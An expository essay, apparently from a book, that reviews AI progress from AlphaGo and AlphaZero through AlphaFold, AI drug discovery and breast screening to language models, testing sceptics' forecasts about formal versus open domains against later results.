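AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a secret match in October 2015. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, one of the strongest players of his time, 4–1 in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game astonished professionals, and DeepMind later reported that the policy network had estimated the chance of a human playing it at about one in ten thousand. Lee won the fourth game with a 78th move that AlphaGo had rated as unlikely. A later version beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017.

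The day before the Seoul match, Brundage gave several reasons not to read too much into AlphaGo. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier go program. It had learned from human games, and its team of 15 to 20 people included go experts. But he also said that learning by self-play alone and superhuman play at other games would justify more confidence that the methods were general.

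DeepMind produced both within two years. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, studied no human games and beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to none. AlphaZero followed in December, and Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied it to go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. A single network supplies both the move probabilities p and the estimated result v. After each self-play game, training adjusts the network to reduce

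(z − v)² − π · log p

together with a small penalty that discourages large weights. Here z is the actual result of the game, and π is the share of the search that each move received. The first term improves the network's estimate of who will win. The second teaches it to choose at once the moves that it previously found only by searching, which makes the next search stronger.

In 100-game matches, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72 against the chess program Stockfish, won 90 and lost 8 against the shogi program Elmo, and beat the Go program AlphaGo Zero 60–40. It examined 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. The University of Alberta notes raise a reasonable doubt about the margin over Stockfish, which may not have had comparable computing resources. AlphaZero passed Stockfish after just four hours of training, but only because 5,000 specialised chips were generating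 its practice games.

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with first showing that a game program could be both general and strong. The training method was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, so nothing AlphaZero learned about chess helped it at shogi.

### What made games special

In May 2017 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a blog post, *AlphaGo, in context*, that listed reasons why such successes might stop at games. He pointed out that go has no element of chance, no hidden information, and a fixed set of discrete moves. He also noted that a game is fairly short and has a clear result, that a computer can simulate it perfectly, and that researchers had a large archive of human games to start from. AlphaGo Zero showed five months later that the archive was unnecessary.

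Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) gathered similar reasons from researchers. Chess and go players have perfect information because both see the whole board. The goal is easy to state as a number. The computer has an exact simulator, and self-play gives it as much practice as it can use against an equally strong opponent. "Games are a very, very unusual thing," said Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington, who was not sure that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily. This was a cautious claim about methods, and later games tested parts of it.

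Of the features thought to make formal domains special, perfect information turned out to matter least. In January 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of two-player poker. Such programs practise against themselves and keep a running total, called regret, of how much more each alternative action would have won, then choose actions in proportion to their positive regret. If raising has a regret of 30 and calling has 10, the program raises three-quarters of the time. In a two-player game, the average of these strategies approaches one that no opponent can beat in the long run.

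That guarantee disappears with more players. Discover's *Artificial Intelligence Just Mastered Go, But One Game Still Gives AI Trouble*, written before the Lee Sedol match, named ten-player no-limit poker as the last game in which people would remain supreme. In 2019 Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables, after training that would have cost about $150 at cloud prices. This result did not cover ten-player games, but it showed that the method could handle hidden cards and several opponents.

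StarCraft II, a war game in which players see only the areas near their own forces, was harder. In February 2018, Quanta Magazine described it as a game that AI still couldn't beat. In January 2019, DeepMind announced that AlphaStar had won ten recorded games against two professionals. AlphaStar then lost a live game. By October it ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players, though DeepMind had not shown that it could beat the very best. AlphaStar began by imitating human games, because random play almost never leads to a sensible strategy.

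Dota 2 matches, played between two teams of five, are long, with thousands of decisions over about 45 minutes. OpenAI's 2017 program had won only one-on-one contests. Its successor, OpenAI Five, lost to professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat the reigning world champions 2–0, in matches limited to 17 of the game's more than one hundred characters. It used self-play on a huge scale and no tree search. Although the game has a clear winner, the program won too rarely to learn from wins alone, so people at OpenAI had to help define progress by also rewarding intermediate gains such as money and kills.

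Self-play worked least well in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate privately and can break any promise. A program that practises only with copies of itself can develop habits that human allies don't share or understand. Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, therefore combined a language model trained on messages from human games with a planner. The planner predicted each player's moves and kept Cicero's own play close to human behaviour. Over 40 anonymous online games, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top tenth of those who had played more than once.

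Some of these games introduced hidden information, chance and long matches, and machines coped. But all of them kept a clear goal and rules that could be simulated exactly. DeepMind's MuZero learned to predict the consequences of its moves instead of receiving the rules, but it still needed the real game to practise in. Chelsea Finn, a robotics researcher, told Quanta Magazine that all these results came from perfectly simulated worlds. No game could test whether machines would succeed without that condition.

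### Beating a superhuman go program

Superhuman play did not make go programs reliable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to defeat KataGo, the strongest freely available go program. It won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, even though it played badly enough for amateurs to beat it. Training it took less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

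Its main trick was to get KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capture the whole ring, a danger that KataGo failed to detect in time. More search reduced the attack's success, but it still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, won 14 of 15 games using the same trick without a computer's help. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, lists five other strong programs with the same weakness.

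Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the trick to its training. The new version never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92 per cent of games.
- The researchers alternated between training an attacker and training a defender, for nine rounds. A new attacker then won 81 per cent of games with less than 5 per cent of the defender's training compute.
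- They replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and ring attacks still worked.

The suspected cause is self-play, because a program that plays only copies of itself rarely encounters such rings of stones and has little chance to learn how they can be captured. The result weakens an assumption, often shared by sceptics and enthusiasts, that mastery of a closed domain is complete within that domain. A program can play far better than any human against ordinary opponents and still make mistakes that a novice could learn to avoid.

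A match in July 2026 showed how strong KataGo remains in ordinary play. The world's best player, Shin Jinseo, beat it 2–1, but with a two-stone head start worth about 18 points. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, reported that Shin had five hours a game plus overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns. In Lantz's *go lives*, the go teacher Nate Morse argues that Shin calculated better in all three games and that KataGo was better at judging who was ahead. If he is right, this reverses the roles people assigned in 1997, when they associated calculation with the machine and intuition with the human.

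### What carried over

Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer, argued soon after the Lee Sedol match that Deep Blue's technology had been useful for little besides chess, and that AlphaGo's would be more widely useful. He was largely right. Neural networks that learn judgement from examples, and reinforcement learning that improves them, were general techniques before DeepMind applied them to go, and remained so. Developers of large language models train them in the same order as the first AlphaGo, first to imitate people and then by trial and error for reward.

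The method claim therefore fits AlphaGo much less well than Deep Blue. Because AlphaGo's methods were general, its victory was also better evidence that AI could succeed in open domains, though the match doesn't show how strong that evidence was.

Tree search carried over less well to language models. In the interview *Eric Jang*, Dwarkesh Patel and Jang, who had rebuilt AlphaGo with modern tools, discuss why. AlphaGo's search suggests a better choice at every move, so each game provides hundreds of separate training examples. A language model trained on whether its final answer is right may write more than 100,000 words and word fragments, with nothing to show which of them helped.

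Unlimited self-play was the hardest advantage to reproduce. A go program can copy itself to create an equally strong opponent and can easily play millions of games. A program learning to run a shop can't create realistic customers and suppliers by copying itself, and if it practised on simulated ones, it would learn only as much as the simulation got right.

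## Protein structure, drug discovery and medical diagnosis

In 2018, soon after AlphaZero taught itself chess, DeepMind suggested that its techniques might help with protein folding. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Quanta Magazine compared the problem to chess. Chemists knew the rules roughly well enough to calculate particular cases, but there were too many possible shapes to search. People already played an online folding game, Foldit, which scored their shapes on stability and feasibility. A machine might train the same way, using reinforcement learning to beat its own best score.

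DeepMind largely solved the prediction problem two years later by training a neural network on known structures, rather than by having it play a folding game.

### Why folding is only partly a game

Like a game, structure prediction has a fixed input and output. The program takes a protein's amino-acid sequence, written as a string of letters, and returns coordinates for its atoms. The chemist Christian Anfinsen argued in his 1972 Nobel Prize speech that the sequence should fully determine the shape. A 1969 estimate put the number of possible shapes for a typical protein at 10³⁰⁰, far more than the 10¹²⁰ possible games of chess, so a program cannot try them all.

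Protein structure prediction also has a numerical score. CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, gives teams the sequences of about 100 proteins whose shapes laboratories have only just found or are still working out. The shapes are unpublished, so teams can't look them up. Independent scientists then compare the predictions with the experimental results. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) describes the main score, the global distance test, as roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places within a threshold distance of their correct positions. The usual version averages the percentages for thresholds of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide). CASP's chair, John Moult, informally considers a score of about 90 competitive with laboratory results.

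The third resemblance is a large archive to learn from. By 2020, laboratories had deposited about 170,000 structures in the public Protein Data Bank.

Protein folding, unlike chess, has no perfect simulator. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) explain in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* that simulating the physics takes too much computation even for a protein of moderate size, that the physical models are not accurate enough, and that a protein's stability depends on its surroundings. Self-play would not help either, because a program could generate millions of folds but would need a laboratory to find out which ones occur in nature, and determining a single structure can take months or years. So the task is not fully formal, although predictions can be checked against past experiments.

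### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure

*Starting at Go* dates the decisive change in approach to about 2010, when researchers who had lost hope in physics alone turned to evidence from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, even when they are far apart in the chain. Comparing the same protein across many species can therefore reveal which amino acids touch.

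AlphaFold 2 uses this evidence in four steps:

1. It searches databases for related sequences and lines them up. It also looks for known structures of similar proteins, though it can work without any.
2. A neural network passes information back and forth between the aligned sequences and a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids. It adjusts the entries in threes, because distances have to be consistent: if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C.
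3. A second part of the network starts with all the amino acids at a single point, then moves and rotates each one into place.
4. The program feeds the result back through the network several times to refine it, and estimates how reliable the position of each amino acid is.

During training, the network predicted structures that laboratories had already found. The training program measured the network's error by lining up the predicted and true structures at each amino acid in turn and calculating how far the atoms were from their correct positions. It capped large errors so that one badly placed section could not outweigh the rest.

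DeepMind also used a trained network to predict about 350,000 unknown structures, then trained a new network on the high-confidence predictions and the experimental structures. This was the closest AlphaFold came to generating its own training data, as AlphaZero had. Adding the predictions improved the results considerably, but Jumper and colleagues report that the network could reach high accuracy from the experimental structures alone.

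At CASP14 in 2020, AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4, and 87.0 on the hardest class of proteins. It scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the targets. Its median error in backbone position, excluding the worst-placed 5 per cent, was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. Venki Ramakrishnan, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said the advance had come decades before many in the field would have predicted. In *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction (CASP)*, the organisers called AlphaFold 2 a solution to the classical problem, "at least for single proteins".

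AlphaFold partly supports the method claim. It used neural networks, including methods that researchers had developed for language and images, but not AlphaZero's tree search or self-play. It also needed a design specific to proteins and data from decades of laboratory work, so it gave little reason to expect equally fast progress in sciences that lack such data.

### From a structure to a medicine

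Sceptics accepted that AlphaFold worked but doubted that it would matter much for medicine. The chemist Derek Lowe, who works in drug discovery, made this case in Chemistry World's *Protein structure prediction is a hard problem, but even harder ones remain*, pointing out that AlphaFold assembles known folding patterns without explaining why proteins fold as they do. That is a fair scientific complaint, but it doesn't show that AlphaFold predicts structures poorly, just as Deep Blue could win at chess without being able to explain the game.

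Lowe had other objections. Some proteins, or parts of them, never settle into one shape, and their disorder seems essential to how they work. Others change shape when a drug molecule binds to them, and there were too few examples of bound structures for a program to learn how. He also said that lack of a structure very rarely holds up a drug project, because chemists test candidate compounds directly on proteins and cells. About 85 per cent of drugs fail in clinical trials, either because researchers have chosen the wrong target in the body or because the drug does something nobody expected, and knowing a protein's structure prevents neither problem.

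Researchers have since overcome some of these limits. Lowe himself reported in Chemistry World that DeepMind and a group at the University of Washington had made similarly impressive progress on complexes of several proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Boltz-2, a 2025 program from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion, estimates how tightly a small molecule will bind to a protein.

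Disordered regions of proteins have been harder to predict. AlphaFold 3 sometimes gives them a definite shape they don't have, and it predicts a fixed structure rather than a protein's movements. In *AlphaFold in drug discovery* (2026), Henderson calls AlphaFold the most significant tool in structural biology for a generation, but says that whether chemists can rely on a predicted structure depends heavily on the target and the question they are asking.

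Lowe was right about what AlphaFold could not do in 2020, but some of those gaps closed within a few years. His objection about clinical failure has held up better. AlphaFold had a large set of reliable protein structures to learn from, and he argued that drug discovery has no data of comparable quality.

### An AI-discovered drug in trials

Rentosertib, a drug from the biotechnology company Insilico Medicine, is the most advanced test of whether AI can help with the rest of the process. It is a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico used AI to choose a target, a protein called TNIK, and to generate a molecule that blocks it. The company went from discovering the target to choosing a drug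 candidate in about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*, a 2026 review, puts the usual time at three to five years.

The mid-stage trial gave 71 patients either a placebo or one of several doses for 12 weeks. The main measure of benefit was forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 in those on the placebo, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, from PUMCH, the Beijing hospital whose team led the trial. The difference of about 119 millilitres is promising, but each group was small and 12 weeks is short for a disease that progresses over years. The most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the quality-of-life data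 as largely inconclusive.

On 9 September 2026, Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large final test before a company applies for approval. It called the trial the world's first for a drug from generative AI. Proffitt (2026), in *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*, reports that the trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients over 52 weeks. The company expects results in December 2029 and, if they are good, approval in September 2030.

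Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so even on this schedule the whole process will take almost eleven years. Finding the candidate took about a seventh of that time, and AI saved 1.5 to 3.5 years. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, said that after the candidate stage "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

A drug designed by people would take just as long to test, so the slow trial is not evidence that AI is bad at drug discovery. A fairer question is whether AI-discovered drugs fail less often than the usual 85 per cent, and one drug can't settle that. Suppose someone is unsure whether such drugs succeed at the usual rate of 15 per cent or at twice that rate. One success in clinical testing would double the odds on the higher rate, and one failure would lower them by only about 18 per cent. Answering the question will therefore take dozens of drugs.

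### Watson moves from a quiz show to cancer treatment

IBM had already tried to adapt a contest-winning machine for medicine. In 2011 its Watson system easily beat Ken Jennings, one of the most successful players of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson interpreted each clue, searched a large store of documents for possible answers and chose the most likely one.

*Jeopardy!* is not a formal game in the way chess is. Its clues can be about almost anything, and many depend on wordplay, making them similar to the riddles that Dreyfus thought no program could handle. But answers are easy to check because every clue has an accepted one, and IBM's engineers could use thousands of old clues to measure whether each change to the system helped.

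IBM sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, a system meant to recommend treatments for individual cancer patients. The health publication STAT found in 2017 that this was proving difficult, according to Quanta Magazine. Yoshua Bengio, a neural network researcher who had worked with the Watson team, told Quanta that *Jeopardy!* questions needed little common sense and that understanding a medical article was much harder. IBM eventually dropped the product, and in 2022 it sold much of its health business to an investment firm.

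Cancer cases don't come with known correct answers, as old quiz clues do. A patient receives one course of treatment, so nobody learns how that patient would have done on another, and the outcome may take years to appear. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained Watson for Oncology largely on hypothetical patients, and studies mostly judged it by how often it agreed with doctors. A system that passes this test has learned to imitate certain specialists, whose choices may not suit a hospital with different patients, drugs or budgets.

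Anyone who took Watson's quiz victory as a sign that it would soon be useful in cancer care was wrong, and sceptics can fairly cite this as evidence for their view. But the failure was of one system and its training, so it is little evidence about later language models, which learn differently.

### AI in breast screening

AI entered clinical use more easily in breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to screening with or without AI. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas for the radiologists and gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one or two of them would read it.

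Breast cancer screening with AI caught 80.5 per cent of cancers, against 73.8 per cent without it. The remaining cancers, known as interval cancers, were found between screenings or within two years of the last one. With or without AI, screening correctly cleared 98.5 per cent of women who did not have cancer. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI also cut radiologists' reading work by 44 per cent.

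The evidence on interval cancers is weaker. There were 82 with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that AI did not increase such cancers by more than 20 per cent, and they succeeded, since the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more.

These figures imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared afterwards in the AI group. Some of the extra cancers would probably have turned up at a later screening, and others may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm. The trial therefore shows that AI helps radiologists find more cancers, but it has not yet shown how many lives this saves.

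AI succeeded here partly because biopsies and later diagnoses show which mammograms contained a cancer, so developers can train a program on old images and researchers can test it on new patients. The software also had a limited job, since radiologists still read every examination and decided what to do. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, said that a hospital basically only has to connect the software to its existing computer systems. Hospitals also had good reason to want it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, a paper on the German programme, describes a shortage of radiologists, who each read hundreds of images a week, most of them with no sign of cancer.

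Mammography is still a nonformal task. Nobody can write down exactly what distinguishes a tumour from harmless tissue, and Dreyfus classed the recognition of varied and distorted patterns as nonformal. The barrier claim is false for this task. The trial also avoided the problem in Dreyfus's story about the tank pictures by testing the software in ordinary clinics, where a network that had learned an accidental feature of its training images would probably do badly.

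The claim that there is a gap between formal and other domains holds up better in medical diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where software points out abnormalities. It treats these separately from open-ended diagnosis, in which a doctor must interpret unstructured information and plan what to do. But part of the apparent difference may arise because a trial of cancer detection is easier to run and score than a trial of good judgement.

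### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known forecast in this field. He said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, would obviously outperform them within five years. He added that it might take ten.

Hinton's ten years ended in 2026, and his prediction was close to right for reading mammograms. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared an AI system with human readers on almost 116,000 cases from five screening services. The system found 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 7.54 for the first human reader, but it would also have recalled more women for further tests (6.5 per cent compared with 5.5 per cent).

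Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists was wrong, and breast radiologists are still in short supply. He correctly predicted that machines would be able to read medical images, a task whose answers can be checked. But he treated that task as the whole job, when radiologists also perform biopsies and advise other doctors.

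## Language and common sense

Language is a much broader test of the barrier claim than a narrow nonformal task like reading mammograms, because a conversation or a text for translation can involve anything people know. Dreyfus accepted it as a test, since he put riddles and context-dependent translation in the class of activities he thought no program could perform.

### The box in the pen

In 1954 Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated about sixty Russian sentences. Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, suggested that machines might be translating in important fields within three to five years. Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation at MIT, came to think his colleagues were pursuing an unattainable goal. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) uses the example "The box was in the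 pen," from a children's story in which Little John finds his lost toy box.

In the sentence "The box was in the pen," "pen" could mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children. Readers who know that the box is a toy box choose the enclosure at once, because they know that a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do the same. A programmer could add a rule for this sentence, but that rule would not help with the next ambiguous sentence.

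Bar-Hillel rejected two proposals for resolving ambiguous words in machine translation. Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped launch the field, had suggested looking at more of the surrounding words, since a word is rarely ambiguous to someone who has read the whole article. Bar-Hillel replied that this works for intelligent readers, who bring their own knowledge to the article, and that Weaver had no grounds for assuming it would work for computers. Colleagues then proposed giving the machine that knowledge. Bar-Hillel called the universal encyclopedia this would require "utterly chimerical", because people know infinitely many facts. For example, anyone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five and fewer than nine. People infer such facts when they need them, and nobody had a serious proposal for getting a machine to make the same inferences in the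 same circumstances.

He accepted that sentences like this might be rare in scientific papers. But he concluded that as long as they turned up at all, a human editor would have to check the machine's work, and this was good advice for decades.

Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written at MIT around 1970, showed how much a computer could do with language if its world was small enough. It controlled a simulated robot arm that moved coloured blocks on a table. A user could tell SHRDLU to find a block taller than the one the arm was holding and put it into the box. The program would work out which block "it" meant, make the move and answer questions about why it had done so. Winograd had written rules for the grammar, the objects and every possible action, so the program could check each reading of a sentence against a complete description of the table.

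The everyday world has no complete formal description like the rules of chess. The Cyc project, which Douglas Lenat started in 1984, tried to write one by entering everyday knowledge by hand. Its staff entered millions of statements but never produced a machine that could hold an ordinary conversation. Bar-Hillel was right that a machine could not be given an encyclopedia of general knowledge, at least if people had to write it.

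### The trophy and the suitcase

In 2011 Hector Levesque of the University of Toronto proposed a test of common sense based on an example in Winograd's thesis. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern developed it into an alternative to the Turing test in *The Winograd Schema Challenge* (2012). Each question asks what a pronoun refers to. In the best-known pair, a trophy won't fit into a brown suitcase "because it's too big" in one sentence and "because it's too small" in the other. The program has to decide whether "it" is the trophy or the suitcase.

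People who read "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big" see immediately that "it" is the trophy. If "big" is changed to "small", they see that "it" is the suitcase. Because the two sentences differ by only one word, a trick such as always choosing the first noun gets one right and the other wrong. A test made from many such pairs uses one sentence from each, chosen at random, so guessing scores 50 per cent on average, while people score about 95.

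The proposal also excluded questions that a program could answer from word associations. If a sentence says that women stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, a program can tell who "they" are without understanding the sentence, because pills can't be pregnant. Levesque and colleagues called the test without such questions "Google-proof", meaning that access to a large collection of English text would probably not help much. A program would need background knowledge that was not in the sentence, and they thought that applying such knowledge was what people mean by thinking.

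In an email in February 2011, Hofstadter warned Ernest Davis that engineers would find clever brute-force techniques for Winograd schemas without solving the problem of understanding. For several years, even those techniques seemed unlikely to succeed. According to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022), six programs entered the only contest, in 2016, and the best scored 58 per cent on a preliminary set of pronoun questions. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5 per cent on the standard collection of 273 sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 per cent.

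Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, joined Kocijan in concluding that machines had passed it without acquiring common sense. Word associations gave away the answer to 37 of the 273 sentences, despite the precautions against this, and scores dropped considerably when other researchers corrected for such clues and scored the answers more strictly. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites work from 2020 in which models did worse when the tense or gender in a sentence was changed or a word was replaced with a synonym.

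These findings justify caution about the models of 2019. But the designers had predicted that a large collection of text would not help, and the models turned out to depend mainly on one. Kocijan and colleagues admit that they wrongly assumed a machine would have to use common sense to interpret the pronoun because people do. Dreyfus had reasoned about chess in much the same way.

### Predicting the next word

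A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. (Most models work with pieces of words, but the principle is the same.) To train one, developers feed it real text and compare its predictions with the word that actually follows. The penalty for each word is

loss = −ln p

where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. The training program then adjusts the numbers inside the network slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this over trillions of words.

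Suppose that a training text reads "The trophy didn't fit in the suitcase, so Ann borrowed a bigger", and that the next word is "suitcase". With made-up numbers, training might change the predictions like this:

| Next word | Probability early in training | Probability later |
|---|---|---|
| suitcase | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| trophy | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Loss, given that the word is "suitcase" | 3.91 | 0.69 |

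Early in training, the network may have learned only that both words are likely in a passage about trophies and suitcases. To predict better, it needs something that works like knowledge that a container must be larger than its contents. Nobody has to state that fact for the network to learn it, because predicting as if it were true improves the network's predictions on texts about packing, parking and pouring.

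A program can use the same probabilities to answer a Winograd question. In one method, it replaces "it" with each candidate in turn and compares the probabilities of the words that follow. If "big" has a probability of 0.20 after "because the trophy is too" and only 0.02 after "because the suitcase is too", the program chooses the trophy. "Small" should be more probable after the suitcase version.

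Language models avoid the regress Dreyfus described, in which every rule about what is relevant needs another rule about when to apply it. Most use a network called a transformer, which calculates how much each earlier word should affect the interpretation of the current one. In Bar-Hillel's story, "toy box" and "Little John" can shift the interpretation of "pen" towards a playpen. The calculation is arithmetic using numbers the network learned in training, so it requires no further rule. Weaver's idea of looking at more of the surrounding words was close to right, provided the machine had first learned from a vast amount of other text.

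Next-word prediction also gave developers a checkable task in an open domain. Nobody can write down what makes a good conversation, but developers can check a model's predictions against the actual next word in any text. They later train the model to answer questions and follow instructions, but most of its general knowledge comes from next-word prediction.

The method claim is therefore right about symbolic AI. Neither Deep Blue's search nor SHRDLU's handwritten rules led to a program that could discuss any subject. In 1997 Dreyfus predicted that a robot would not understand natural language if its programmers gave it symbols and rules, and that prediction has held up. But the barrier claim is false for language. Present models translate Bar-Hillel's story correctly, solve new riddles and discuss almost any subject. Dreyfus's qualification about "presently conceivable techniques" can protect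 his claim, but only by limiting it to the methods of 1972. Bar-Hillel ruled out every imaginable program, although his paper quoted Weaver, who had imagined something like the program that eventually worked.

### Forecasts about language models

Several prominent sceptics made forecasts while language models were improving, and some gave examples specific enough to score.

In 2019 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another of Kocijan's co-authors, distinguished between closed-end problems, such as go, and open-ended ones. He gave conversation as an open-ended problem that AI had not solved. That was accurate at the time but soon became outdated. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and people were soon talking to it about whatever they liked. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, ran a version of the Turing test in which judges exchanged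 messages with a person and a program for five minutes. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to adopt a particular personality, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time.

Dreyfus had endorsed the Turing test as a criterion for critics, so by his own standard this result counts heavily against the barrier claim. It isn't conclusive, because the test lasted only five minutes. Levesque and colleagues had complained in 2012 that a contest with the same time limit let programs get by on jokes and evasions. The everyday use of chatbots for long technical conversations is better evidence, because evasion wouldn't help there.

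Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, both computational linguists, argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text cannot, in principle, learn meaning. They defined meaning as the relation between words and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns the world outside language, and they reasoned that such a model is given only the words.

They illustrated this with a clever octopus. Two people stranded on separate islands talk by telegraph, and the octopus taps the undersea cable. After studying their messages long enough, it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk, but when the other person asks for advice about a coconut catapult, or about fending off a bear with only some sticks, it has nothing useful to suggest because it has never encountered any of these things.

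Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and got useless replies. GPT-2 also failed to complete "Three plus five equals" correctly, and they argued that the problem was beyond any model trained purely on language. GPT-3, published the same year as their paper and trained only to predict text, added two-digit numbers without a mistake in OpenAI's tests when the prompt included a few worked examples. Current models also give sensible advice about bears.

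The forecast about arithmetic was wrong almost as soon as it appeared. The octopus thought experiment is misleading partly because the octopus hears only two people chatting, whereas a language model learns from the writing of many millions of people, some of whom have described bears, sticks and catapults in detail. The argument about meaning still holds, since it follows from a definition, but it no longer supports the practical predictions that made it interesting. Bender and Koller also accepted that a system might learn meaning from other kinds of data, and many current models are trained on images as well as text.

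Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a physical example on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022. If someone puts an object on a table and pushes the table, the object moves too. LeCun believed that no text explains this because it is so obvious, and said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it from text. By 2023 language models could correctly say what happens to the object. Some may have been trained on discussions of his example, but they could also answer similar questions about cups on trays and books on trolleys. LeCun was wrong that text lacks the information, but he may still be right that text is a poor way to learn how to move objects, which is a different skill from answering questions about them.

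### Performance and understanding

Sceptics often reply that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding. The philosopher John Searle made the best-known version of this argument in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows a rule book so well that his written answers pass for those of a Chinese speaker. If Searle is right, no conversation can show that a machine understands.

The argument may matter for whether machines have minds, but it doesn't limit what they can do. The man in the room could give excellent advice about running a shop. Anyone who predicts that machines will perform badly because they lack understanding needs a different claim, that systems without understanding will fail on questions that differ from what they have learned.

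Kocijan and colleagues point out that a system trained on pronoun questions might use the fact that large objects don't fit in small containers only to answer those questions, and fail to apply it when planning how to load a van. This was a serious possibility for the models of 2019, which researchers had often trained specifically on Winograd sentences. It is less plausible for current models, which use the same fact in stories, packing advice and computer programs, though they still sometimes fail to apply what they know.

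### Simple mistakes and false statements in 2026

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. Wunderlich put the question to 53 models ten times each in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, and only five answered correctly every time.

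People discussing the result online connected it with the frame problem, the old difficulty of getting a machine to identify which unstated facts matter. It also closely resembles Dreyfus's complaint about relevance. Every model has encountered the fact that the car has to be there to be washed, but the short distance made walking look sensible.

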